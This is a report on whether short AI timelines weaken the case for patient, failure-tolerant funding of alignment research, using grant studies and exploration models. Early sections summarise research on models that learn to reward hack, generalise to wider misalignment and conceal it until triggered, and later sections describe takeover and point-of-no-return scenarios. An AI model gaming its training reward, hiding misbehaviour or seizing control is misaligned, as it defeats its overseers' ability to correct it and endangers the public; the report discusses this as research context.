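# Do short AI timelines weaken the case for patient, failure-tolerant alignment funding?

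## Patient funding and the problem of a deadline

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including in situations their developers did not foresee. This is difficult partly because a model can score well on its training measure and still act unsafely in a different setting, as *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains. Governments, charitable funds and individual donors pay for much of this work and have to decide how long to wait for results.

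Other sciences offer some evidence that patient funding helps, chiefly a comparison of biomedical researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists on shorter grants. Alignment differs from biomedicine because its results may be needed by a date that nobody knows. A person's *AI timelines* are their probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive, and timelines are *short* when much of the probability falls within a few years. The capability that matters most here is *transformative AI*, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, as AI that brings civilisational change, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose that threshold because people would mostly want their plans to produce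 results before it is reached. Forecasts of the date vary enormously, and Ord's own is broad, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from three years to a hundred.

### Fast work and slow work

Some alignment research produces useful results within months. Most of this research tests or fixes existing models, as in recent work on reward hacking, where a model scores well on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach. In November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* reported that models that learn to cheat in this way can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. By April 2026, *Conditional misalignment* had reported that common fixes can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

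In September, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested two fixes for the wider misalignment that can accompany reward hacking. In models trained without any fix, misalignment rose when reward hacking began, and there was no such rise in training runs that never learned to hack. The first fix, inoculation prompting, adds instructions during training that present the hacking as acceptable in that context. Models trained this way still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to. The second fix was to train a model on synthetic documents written to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model kept this belief under hostile questioning and debate, but the belief did not protect it against the wider misalignment. Within ten months, researchers had identified a problem, warned about the usual remedies, and found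 one remedy that worked in these tests and one that did not.

A *long-horizon agenda* is a line of alignment research that human researchers would need at least five years to make useful in practice. Many of these agendas belong to agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is and what kinds of agent are possible. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out one such agenda, which was to clear up the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values correctly. He gave it better than even odds of working in time. His median estimate was perhaps 10 to 15 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas.

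Wentworth is unusual in having estimated how long his work would take. In his update a year later, *The Plan* (2022), he gave his private estimate of about eight years, roughly three to settle the core concepts and five to get from theory to practice, though he expected the two phases to overlap. Much of the effort has gone into what he calls natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds would summarise the world in the same high-level terms. His standard example is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any observer soon loses track of them individually, and the best remaining predictions depend only on the energy, the number of particles and the volume. If human concepts are natural in this sense, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI system and aim the system at them. The three years for core concepts would have run out around the end of 2024. *The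 Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports one rigorous mathematical result to build on and describes the search for the next one as wide open. That is slower than he estimated, although one late milestone is weak evidence about a programme of this kind.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, another case, aims to build on the existing theory of machine learning to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could eventually use that theory to prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions. The results so far are theorems, which are not ready for developers to use on models. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, for example, extends a known theory of regret bounds (limits on how much a learner loses by not knowing the best course of action from the start) to a setting that demands more robust decisions. Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018.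 In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) was fairly optimistic that it leads to a solution but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time, because most of the work was still ahead.

In the 2025 update, Wentworth argues for funding patient research even though faster work produces results every few months. He says that engineering by trial and error tends to succeed where a solid theory has already narrowed the search. The reward-hacking papers give this argument a little support. If a fix can hide a fault without removing it, testers need some account of what the training changed, and more tests of the same sort may not provide one.

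### One grant under two funders

Suppose that a foundation pays a two-person theory group to hire a third mathematician. The group wants to prove when a trained system's good behaviour will carry over to unfamiliar situations. This grant is invented, but it resembles a real request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, in which Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund for about a year of salary and costs for a third researcher. The request raised nothing. Her group had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. She listed the likely causes of the project's failure as finding nobody suitable, hiring somebody who turned out not to be skilled enough, and choosing a research direction that did not work out.

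In the first year of the hypothetical grant, the group spends nine months looking for a mathematician and publishes no papers. In the second year, the new recruit finds a counterexample that shows the group's main approach doesn't work. In the third year, the group proves a theorem, but only for toy systems far simpler than anything in use. By the end of the fifth year, the group has extended the theorem to a broad class of systems, and in the seventh, engineers turn it into a test that a company can run on a real model.

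A strict funder would stop supporting the work before the fifth year. The funder's *review horizon*, the time it waits before judging whether to continue support, is twelve months. After the first year it finds no papers and grants one more year. After the second it finds a refuted idea and moves the money to a team that tests current models.

A patient funder sets the review horizon at five years and adds *failure tolerance*, a commitment not to cut support because early results are poor. Its grant is a *protected bet*, shielded from ordinary short-term review for a fixed period. The grant letter can still contain a *kill criterion*, a condition set in advance under which the project stops. Here the project might stop if it makes no hire within eighteen months, or if someone proves that no theorem of the desired kind can exist. The counterexample in the second year meets neither condition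 because it refutes only one approach to the goal, so the work continues.

The story makes patience look good because its ending was chosen for that purpose. After two years, a group that will never prove anything useful can look exactly the same as the group in the story, and the patient funder will pay for three more years of its work too. Short timelines also impose a deadline. If transformative AI arrives in the fourth year, the patient funder will have a theorem about toy systems, while the strict funder will have had two years of tests on models in use.

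### The argument from short timelines

The case against patience generalises that last outcome. In outline:

1. Patience pays only after a delay, often of many years.
2. Transformative AI may arrive before the delay is over.
3. Work finished after that date is worth little.
4. So money should move from long-horizon agendas to work that pays off fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made a version of this argument about careers in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, arguing that if timelines are short, plans that take a long time to produce benefits are bad because the benefits may come too late. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applied a similar standard to research, complaining that very little of it came with a plan for solving the core difficulties in under five years. It expressed particular doubt about mathematical proofs, arguing that nearly all progress in deep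 learning had come from experiment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that pioneered agent foundations, reasoned similarly. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that the field would make progress quickly enough. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority, though the institute continued to support some technical research.

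A little arithmetic shows how much each premise has to carry. Let *S* be the *survival probability*, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the time a project is due to pay off. Let *V* be the project's value if it finishes in time and *R* whatever value it keeps if it does not. The expected value of the slow project is then

*S* × *V* + (1 − *S*) × *R*.

A fast project of the same cost is almost certain to finish in time and is worth *F*. The argument holds when *F* is larger than that sum. With a survival probability of one half and *R* at zero, the slow project has to be worth more than twice as much as the fast one to justify funding it instead. If a late or unfinished project keeps a quarter of its value, the threshold falls to 1.6 times. The four numbered lines don't specify any of these quantities, and critics have disputed all of them.

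One objection concerns *S* and denies that the deadline is near enough to matter. The second premise claims only that transformative AI *may* come first, which can be true even if the chance is small. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy put dangerous AI multiple decades away. She also pointed out that the date depends partly on policy. If campaigns to delay AI succeed, there will be more time, and somebody has to have a use for it. This is one researcher's opinion, and MIRI, which had earlier funded some of her work, came to the opposite one. Ord's argument for planning under broad timelines, discussed below, offers a way to test this premise without settling whose forecast is right.

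The step from the first three lines to the fourth relies on a hidden premise that the lost time outweighs neglect. A different objection accepts the risk of finishing late but rejects this premise. *Neglectedness* is how little money and labour a problem receives, and it matters because extra work usually helps more where little has been done. If slow agendas are severely neglected, *V* may exceed *F* by more than the factor of two in the example. A follow-up note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports more open problems ready for work than researchers to take them on. This is a sign of neglect, although a field can also be short of people because others have judged it unpromising. The same grant may also do more good in some futures than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses *leverage* to mean the expected effect of a resource if a particular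 timeline turns out to be the true one, and treats it as separate from how probable that timeline is. The two attempts to calculate which timeline the money should aim at quantify these trade-offs.

The remaining premise to challenge is *R*, that unfinished work is worthless. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues that an incomplete agenda can still direct the AI systems that later do alignment research, so people would start a line of work and machines would continue it. Passing on an unfinished agenda in this way is a *hand-off*. Nesov's proposal has its own case below because it depends heavily on whether the AI systems that receive the work would be competent and trustworthy enough to continue it.

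### Three deadlines

In this report, "the deadline" means the arrival of transformative AI unless a cited source defines it differently. People discussing timelines often conflate three dates that can be years apart.

The earliest deadline that matters for a slow agenda may be the arrival of AI that automates AI research. This is bad news for a funder who counts only on human labour, because everything afterwards is likely to speed up. For Nesov, it is also when AI can start helping with the agenda. By then, the agenda needs to be understood well enough for somebody to tell the AI systems what to work on, which is much easier than finishing it.

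Another possible deadline is the arrival of AI that could take over if it were misaligned, one of Ord's marks of transformative AI. Even this deadline may differ between research agendas. David Manheim, replying to Nesov, argued that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could arrive long after early AGI, and that aligning early AGI does not necessarily solve the problem for superintelligence. If he is right, theory that comes too late for the first dangerous systems might still be in time for much more capable ones, provided that people have kept control in between.

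The last date on which a safety method can still be adopted is harder to foresee. Kokotajlo calls it the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it, and argues that it could come years before any takeover. In one of his examples, a highly capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, weaker systems are so widespread in the economy and so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have so damaged society's capacity for shared reasoning that neither companies nor governments can be convinced to take the risk seriously. He adds that people may instead lose their influence gradually over several years, rather than on a single day.

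An agenda can miss one deadline and still meet another. Suppose, for illustration, that AI automates AI research in 2029, developers become unwilling to change their methods after 2031, and AI capable of taking over arrives in 2033. A new training method that is ready in 2032 would arrive a year before the takeover date but would be useless, because nobody would adopt it. A mathematical theory that people alone would complete in 2040 would miss all three dates. But if researchers have stated its open problems clearly by 2029, AI might finish it by 2031, while developers are still willing to use it. This requires AI to become good at research before developers stop changing their methods. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, the chance to adopt anything disappears while AI is still weak at most other tasks, so handing the problems to AI in 2029 would be too late.

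## The Howard Hughes comparison, and its logic when time is limited

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) compared the careers of similar scientists supported on very different terms by two large American funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the country's largest public funder of biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, urges its researchers to take risks, even if they might fail.

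A standard NIH grant typically lasted three years and paid for a specified project. NIH reviewers wanted a good deal of preliminary evidence before approving anything, and a scientist who failed to win renewal lost the money at once. Howard Hughes funded most of its investigators for five years, usually renewed the appointment at least once, and let them drop an idea that was not working and start another. It called this funding "people, not projects". Investigators who lost the appointment received two more years of money while they looked for other support. They published 29 papers on average in their first five years but submitted only their five most notable for each review. They also defended their plans before a panel of eminent scientists.

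Investigators considered the first review lenient, and the records support this view. About 15 percent lost their appointments at the first review, and 28 percent of the remainder did at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but publications made no detectable difference at the first. Howard Hughes thus gave investigators about five years before a review, tolerated failure at that review, and only later began to judge them by results.

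### The design and the results

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom Howard Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The prizes were small, one-off grants, so the winners still depended on funders such as the NIH. The main analysis excluded four investigators whose records were too strong to match with anyone and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment, leaving 417 scientists.

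The two groups differed at the start. For example, Howard Hughes investigators already had more highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their publications, funding, type of laboratory and other characteristics, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like Howard Hughes appointees. They then compared how much each group's output had changed between 1986–94 and 1998–2006, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between people, such as one scientist being more diligent than another.

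By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent. The effect was larger for more-cited papers, at 55 percent for those in the top 5 percent of their year and 96 percent for those in the top 1 percent. Investigators also moved into newer topics, reused fewer of their old subject keywords, and were cited in a wider range of journals.

Howard Hughes investigators also produced 35 percent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. If the institute had merely picked rising stars, their successes should have increased and their failures decreased, so an increase in both is some evidence that investigators were taking larger risks. The evidence on failure is weaker than the evidence on success because the researchers could not use the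 before-and-after comparison for flops, and the increase in a second measure, papers in the bottom quarter of all papers by citations, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Four or five years before any gain

For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at nearly the same rate. For a time the prize winners had slightly more papers among the most-cited 5 percent, though the difference could easily be chance. The Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead only four to five years after appointment. The headline figures compare the years before appointment with a period that starts in 1998, so they leave out most of the early years when the programme had no visible effect. A funder who compared the groups after three years would have concluded that the extra money and freedom had made no difference.

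Some of the delay came from the scientists themselves. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators how they had used their freedom. Some had waited for their first renewal before branching out, while others had been eager to start on a new disease or laboratory animal immediately. Papers also take time to write and publish, so the useful ideas must have come somewhat earlier than the publication dates.

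Mario Capecchi, a Nobel laureate and Howard Hughes investigator, famously made a bet that took this long. In 1980, NIH reviewers urged him to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought the experiments were almost certain to fail. He took the grant and put nearly all his effort into the plan anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it could work, and the reviewers of his renewal told him they were glad he had ignored them. He had a strict funder and got the evidence just in time, and he later wrote that without it the funding would have stopped abruptly.

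Transformative AI could arrive before research with this lag produces results. Suppose it has a constant chance of arriving each year. If that chance is 10 percent, a project that needs four years to produce results has a 66 percent chance of doing so in time, and one that needs five years has a 59 percent chance. At 30 percent a year, the chances fall to 24 and 17 percent, and at 50 percent, to 6 and 3 percent. These are only the chances of reaching the point where the Howard Hughes gains began, and most of the benefit came in later years. However, the lag may not be as long in alignment research, which doesn't have to wait for mice to breed.

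### Whether patience caused the gains

Howard Hughes did not choose its investigators at random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the candidates it narrowly rejected, so they could match scientists only on what the records show. A good jury might recognise people who are about to do something bold before their publications show it, and those people would have branched out under any funder. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely to explain much, because the early-career prizes had similar juries and the two groups were well matched beforehand on the novelty of their topics.

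Another difficulty is that Howard Hughes investigators had generous research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if truly creative ideas are scarce, because extra money would then buy few extra papers however well a funder spent it. They may be right, but a foundation choosing between one large five-year grant and several ordinary ones needs to know the return per dollar, and the study does not establish that patient funding improves it.

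The prestige of an appointment could also have attracted extra citations. In a separate study, Azoulay and two other colleagues tested this on papers that investigators had published before their appointments. The appointment could not have changed the quality of these papers, and the study found only a very modest rise in their citations. Talented students may have mattered more. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. Some of the gain may therefore have come from ambitious young researchers choosing Howard Hughes laboratories.

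Even if the programme caused all of the gains, Howard Hughes changed several conditions at once. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, a 2021 review by José Luis Ricón, points out that such a comparison can't show whether the size of an award or its length produced the gains. Howard Hughes has since lengthened its terms from five years to seven, but Ricón found no solid evidence that seven is better than five or four. The Howard Hughes comparison supports the whole package for exceptional scientists much more strongly than it supports lengthening an ordinary grant.

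Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested that narrower proposal. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American research institutions and asked each to imagine receiving a grant. The survey randomly set the grant's value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make in their research, out of five options that included taking on riskier projects and working faster. Because the terms were random, differences in the answers could not come from better scientists winning longer grants.

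On average, the length of the grant had no detectable effect on whether professors chose riskier projects, but it did have an effect among those with tenure. Doubling the length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among the others. Myers and Tham note that this fits the Howard Hughes result, since those investigators were elite scientists who had tenure or were clearly on the way to it. An untenured researcher may face a tenure decision in two years, and an eight-year grant does little to change what they must produce before then.

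Most of the effects were small. Myers and Tham calculate that realistic changes to a grant, of 15 to 30 percent, would shift the chance of a professor choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year. Doubling a grant's length also cut the share who chose to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. A funder who offers more time to encourage risk may therefore get slower work as well, and a deadline makes that a bigger problem in alignment than in most fields.

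The professors were describing what they would do with hypothetical money, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey. They may not know how they would behave after several years of secure funding. Still, the survey is the better guide to the effect of grant length alone, and its result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make alignment research bolder just by changing the length of a grant. The researcher Kosoy hoped to hire for a year would have been more like an untenured professor than a Howard Hughes investigator. For such a person, a believable promise of continued employment probably matters more than the length of any one grant.

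### Why an early failure can be worth paying for

Azoulay and two coauthors designed their comparison to test a theory by one of them, the economist Gustavo Manso. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) starts from a choice between exploiting a method that people already understand and exploring a new one. Its basic model has two periods of work, each ending in success or failure.

The known method succeeds with probability *p*₁. Nobody knows the new method's true success rate, but the researcher initially estimates it at *e*, lower than *p*₁. If the new method succeeds once, the researcher raises the estimate to *q*, higher than *p*₁, and keeps using the new method. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the known method.

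Someone who uses the known method twice can expect 2 × *p*₁ successes. Someone who explores can expect *e* successes in the first period. In the second period, they will be using the new method with probability *e*, and the old one otherwise. Their expected total is

*e* + *e* × *q* + (1 − *e*) × *p*₁.

Exploring is the better choice when this is at least 2 × *p*₁, which rearranges to

*e* ≥ *p*₁ / (1 + *q* − *p*₁).

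Suppose a known method works half the time (*p*₁ = 0.5) and a new one would look 80 percent reliable after a single success (*q* = 0.8). The new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is above 0.38. A method that will probably fail can therefore be worth trying over one with even odds, because a failure uses up only one period and a success improves the odds in the next.

If an employer pays for first-period success, or fires people for first-period failure, the known method is safer for the researcher, even when exploring would be better for both of them over the two periods. Manso shows that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success. The employer must also commit to it in advance, because they may be tempted to go back on the deal once the first results are bad. The Howard Hughes programme, with its lenient first review and stricter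 second one, is close to the contract Manso describes.

### Adding a deadline

Manso remarks that people should be willing to sacrifice more at the start if they have more periods in which to use what they learn. The rest of this calculation is this report's own arithmetic and does not appear in his paper. Let there be *n* periods after the first. The researcher still tries the new method once, keeps it after a success and abandons it after a failure. The gain from a success, *q* − *p*₁, now repeats *n* times, and the rule becomes: explore if

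*e* ≥ *p*₁ / (1 + *n* × (*q* − *p*₁)).

With the same numbers as before, the bar for trying a new method is 0.5 when there are no later periods, because the researcher can't use anything they learn. It falls to 0.38 with one later period, 0.20 with five and 0.13 with ten. These figures slightly overstate how promising a new method has to be, because a researcher who could also change course after later results would do at least as well.

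Nobody knows *n* when the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI. Suppose that AI arrives with probability *h* after each period and that successes after that date are worth nothing. The expected number of later periods is then (1 − *h*)/*h*. Because the expected gain from exploring rises in proportion to *n*, this average can replace *n* in the rule. If *h* is 10 percent, the expected number of later periods is nine and the bar is about 0.14. At 30 percent, the expected number is 2.3 and the bar is 0.29. At 50 percent, the expected number is one and the bar is 0.38.

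A new method might either work 80 percent of the time or never work. If there is a 10 percent chance that time runs out after each period, a researcher should try the method if there is at least a one-in-six chance that it works. At 30 percent, they should want slightly better than a one-in-three chance, and at 50 percent, nearly one in two. Shorter timelines therefore rule out the more speculative methods, but even at 50 percent, a researcher should still try some methods that look worse than the established one.

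A period in the model is the time it takes to try something and learn whether it worked, which need not be a year. If AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving in a given quarter is about 8.5 percent. A group that gets a clear result every quarter can expect nearly eleven more results after its first, and its bar is 0.12, compared with 0.29 for a group that gets results yearly. The table gives the bar for other combinations, still with *p*₁ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8.

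| Chance that AI arrives each year | A result every quarter | A result every year | A result every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 30 percent | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 50 percent | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

A group with quarterly results and a 30 percent yearly risk can try slightly more speculative ideas than a group with yearly results and a 10 percent risk. The length of the learning cycle matters about as much as the forecast, and researchers can sometimes shorten it. AI tools might shorten it further, a possibility discussed below with Nesov's proposal.

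The comparison assumes that a quarterly result is as informative as a yearly one, which will often be false. A theory group might have an encouraging lemma after three months and still have almost no idea whether the programme will succeed. In the model, weak evidence means a lower *q*. If a yearly success raises the estimate to 0.8 but a quarterly success raises it only to about 0.57, quarterly cycles lose all their advantage over yearly ones at a yearly risk of 30 percent.

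Manso also notes that exploration is worth more to a team, because everyone can use what one member discovers. This can offset a near deadline. Suppose ten groups would adopt a new method if one group found that it worked. Only that group runs the experiment, but the benefit in each later period is ten times as large. Even if the deadline has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each period, the bar falls from 0.38 to about 0.13. On this reasoning, a funder with short timelines should favour experiments whose results others can use quickly.

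### Twenty periods in an hour

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which failure tolerance brought benefits within a single session of about an hour. Participants managed a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, price, colour and amounts of sugar and lemon from more than six million combinations, then saw their profit and a hint from customers.

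In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling strong green lemonade at a high price in the business district. This was decent advice, but the manager had never tried another location. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school. Participants who moved there without changing the recipe and the price would do badly at first, so they had to accept some poor results before the new location looked good.

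Ederer and Manso paid one group a fixed wage, a second group half of its profits from all 20 periods, and a third group half of its profits from only the last ten. The third scheme, which they call the exploration contract, rewarded later success without penalizing early failure. By the final period, 80 percent of the people on it were selling at the school, compared with 60 percent on the fixed wage and 40 percent on ordinary profit sharing. They also earned the highest average profits over all 20 periods, including the first ten, from which they received nothing.

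Participants on the fixed wage were just as free to fail, but they had no reason to search carefully. Only 55 percent of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent on the exploration contract. A funder who copies Howard Hughes's lenient first review without the demanding second one might similarly end up with researchers who have plenty of freedom but put less effort into learning from it.

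Behaviour in the second half of the session fits the arithmetic above. People whose pay depended on profits experimented less after the tenth period, which Ederer and Manso attribute to a discovery being worth less with fewer periods left to use it. Experimentation hardly declined among people on the fixed wage.

Two further groups had the exploration contract with a threat attached. Their session would end after ten periods if they had earned too little by then, though they could earn enough by following the old manager's advice. Ederer and Manso also offered one of these groups a payment if their session ended early. Among participants who reached the end, 65 percent of that group were selling at the school, compared with only 45 percent of the group without the payment. The threat lowered this share mainly by discouraging exploration in the first half, when participants tried other locations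 47 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent under the plain exploration contract. The two-year phase-down at Howard Hughes resembles the payment because it makes losing the appointment less damaging.

The experiment separates failure tolerance from slowness, which the Howard Hughes comparison could not do. It also assigned people at random, so talent and prestige cannot explain the result. But players in the lemonade game learned immediately and exactly how well they had done, and a better strategy was certain to exist. Only some alignment research meets those conditions. Testing fixes for reward hacking comes fairly close, because researchers can train a model, measure its misbehaviour and try something else. A group looking for the right definition of an agent has no comparable measure of its progress.

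### When only finished work counts

The model fits alignment least well in assuming that research produces benefits in every period. A biologist who finds a better technique in the fourth year has already published useful papers in the first three, but much alignment work may protect nobody until it is finished.

Suppose all that counts is how well the safety method in use performs in the period when AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is constant from one period to the next, the rule for exploring is exactly the same as before. Each period's chance of being the last one is proportional to the chance of reaching it, so the early and late periods keep the same relative weights.

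A long wait before the new approach produces its first result changes the answer. In this case, the known method produces results every year, while the new one produces none during the wait. If the new approach then succeeds, it produces results every year from that point, and if it fails, the researcher returns to the known method. With *p*₁ = 0.5, *q* = 0.8 and a 10 percent yearly chance of arrival, the minimum initial chance of success that justifies trying the new approach rises from 0.14 for a one-year wait to 0.29 for two years and 0.45 for three. With a 30 percent yearly chance of arrival, the minimum is 0.71 for a two-year wait, and no initial chance is high enough for a three-year wait, because even certain success would not make up for the years without results.

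A long-horizon agenda can still pass if its success would be worth more than success with the known method, and its supporters believe it would be worth far more. If an agenda has a five-year wait and a 0.3 chance of a good first result, each of its successes has to be worth 1.8 times one of the known method's at a yearly risk of 10 percent, about seven times at 30 percent, and 29 times at 50 percent. Somebody who thinks current methods will fail on the systems that matter, as Wentworth thinks engineering without theory will, could easily accept a multiple of seven, but somebody who expects current methods to be roughly adequate could not.

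These multiples assume that the funder learns nothing during the five years. Ricón, writing on Nintil, disputes that any long project is like this. He could not think of one that outsiders were unable to assess as it went along, and he argues that even in pure theory, experienced colleagues can judge whether failed attempts are the right sort of failure. He criticises Manso's model for leaving out these interim assessments and considering only final results, and suggests that a series of shorter grants with milestones could support the same long projects.

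If he is right, the calculation changes considerably. Suppose a perfect reviewer could tell after one year whether the five-year agenda would succeed, and the researchers would stop if it would not. At a yearly risk of 30 percent, the required multiple falls from about seven to about four, and at 10 percent it falls from 1.8 to 1.15. Real reviewers are much less reliable. The NIH panel that told Capecchi to abandon his best idea consisted of experts in his field.

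## Two attempts to calculate which timeline the money should aim at

The multiples above compare a slow project with a fast one under a single forecast. A funder who thinks AI might arrive in three years or in thirty also has to choose which future to prepare for, because work suited to one may be useless in the other. Money can do more good in the less likely future if almost nobody else is preparing for it.

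Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to quantify this choice in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill did the same in a January 2026 note for Forethought. Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that people were doing too little to prepare for AI that comes early. Taylor and MacAskill reach a similar view for researchers who can start immediately, but they think funders should prepare for AI that comes somewhat later.

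### What to do early and what to leave until later

Cotton-Barratt was building on Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which asks when different kinds of work do most to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less anyone knows about its form or how to deal with it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI was more dangerous, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades in advance could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

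Ord also gave several reasons to start early. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Lasting improvements to skills and organisations help for longer if people make them sooner. Growth can compound, and he suggested that an early hour spent on recruiting could lead to a hundred later hours of work. These reasons apply only weakly to a mathematician proving theorems about agents, unless the theorems attract other mathematicians.

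Serial depth is more relevant to slow research. Some work consists of stages that must be done in order, so hiring more people later won't make up for a late start. Wentworth's plan is roughly like this, since theory is supposed to come before practice.

However, serial depth was the factor Ord was least certain about. He accepted that some deep research should start before the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years before. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most, and starting early also risks working on the wrong problem. If two years is typical, much of the delay in a long-horizon agenda comes from having few people, and a funder could shorten it by hiring. Supporters of such an agenda therefore need to explain which of its steps have to wait for earlier ones.

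In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on setting the course and growing the field, and leaving most direct research until afterwards. He relied partly on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That decade has passed, so his schedule now allows for more direct research. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection when the AI may be only a few years away, though it still applies to theory meant for systems that nobody can yet describe.

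### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt added that only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many more people will be able to prepare for AI that comes later. If extra work helps less as the total grows, each unit of work on the early scenario should count for more. The size of this effect depends on how quickly returns diminish.

He took his answer from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which treats a problem as having a threshold. People solve it when total effort reaches the threshold, and not before. For a problem such as defining human values precisely, nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. Someone this ignorant might reasonably spread their belief evenly over the plausible orders of magnitude. If the threshold lies somewhere between *a* and *b*, the chance of having solved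 the problem after *x* units of effort is then

ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

Success rises with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of the total adds the same chance. Taking the derivative gives the value of one more unit:

1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*)).

The second factor in the denominator is a constant, so the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/*x*. Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years adds a one-third chance of success, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another third but takes ten times as much work. One more researcher-year therefore adds about 0.14 percentage points if the total will be 100 researcher-years, and a tenth of that if the total will be 1,000. In a companion piece, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields.

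The rule is an approximation, and it can go badly wrong when people know something about the minimum effort required. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with a component that predictably requires 1,000 units of work, so 500 units can't complete it. A long-horizon agenda could easily have a minimum like this, especially if its steps are serial. Suppose it needs at least 2,000 researcher-years, and people will manage only 1,000 before AI arrives in the early scenario. Another researcher-year then adds nothing in that scenario, even though the 1/*x* rule makes it look especially valuable. The rule also assumes that a solution exists. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it does, the value of working on the problem halves.

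### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios. In *S*, roughly human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years of 2015 (by 2035). In *L*, it arrives later, 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out longer timelines because he thought current work would matter less in them.

His first model measures the direct value of a little extra work, assuming that it has no effect on how much work other people do. The value, *v*, is the probability of facing the scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. With logarithmic returns, the comparison becomes

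*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)].

The terms are:

- *p*, the probability of the scenario;
- *n*, how relevant work done today will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness;
- *r*, the total relevant resources that people will have put into the problem by the time they need a solution.

The resource ratio has *L* in the numerator because extra work is worth more where total resources are smaller. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at the institute to estimate each ratio. Their median estimates were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources. They thought early AI was about a fifth as likely as later AI, today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and early AI would receive a tenth of the resources. Multiplying the ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early AI is worth about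 three times as much as one on later AI.

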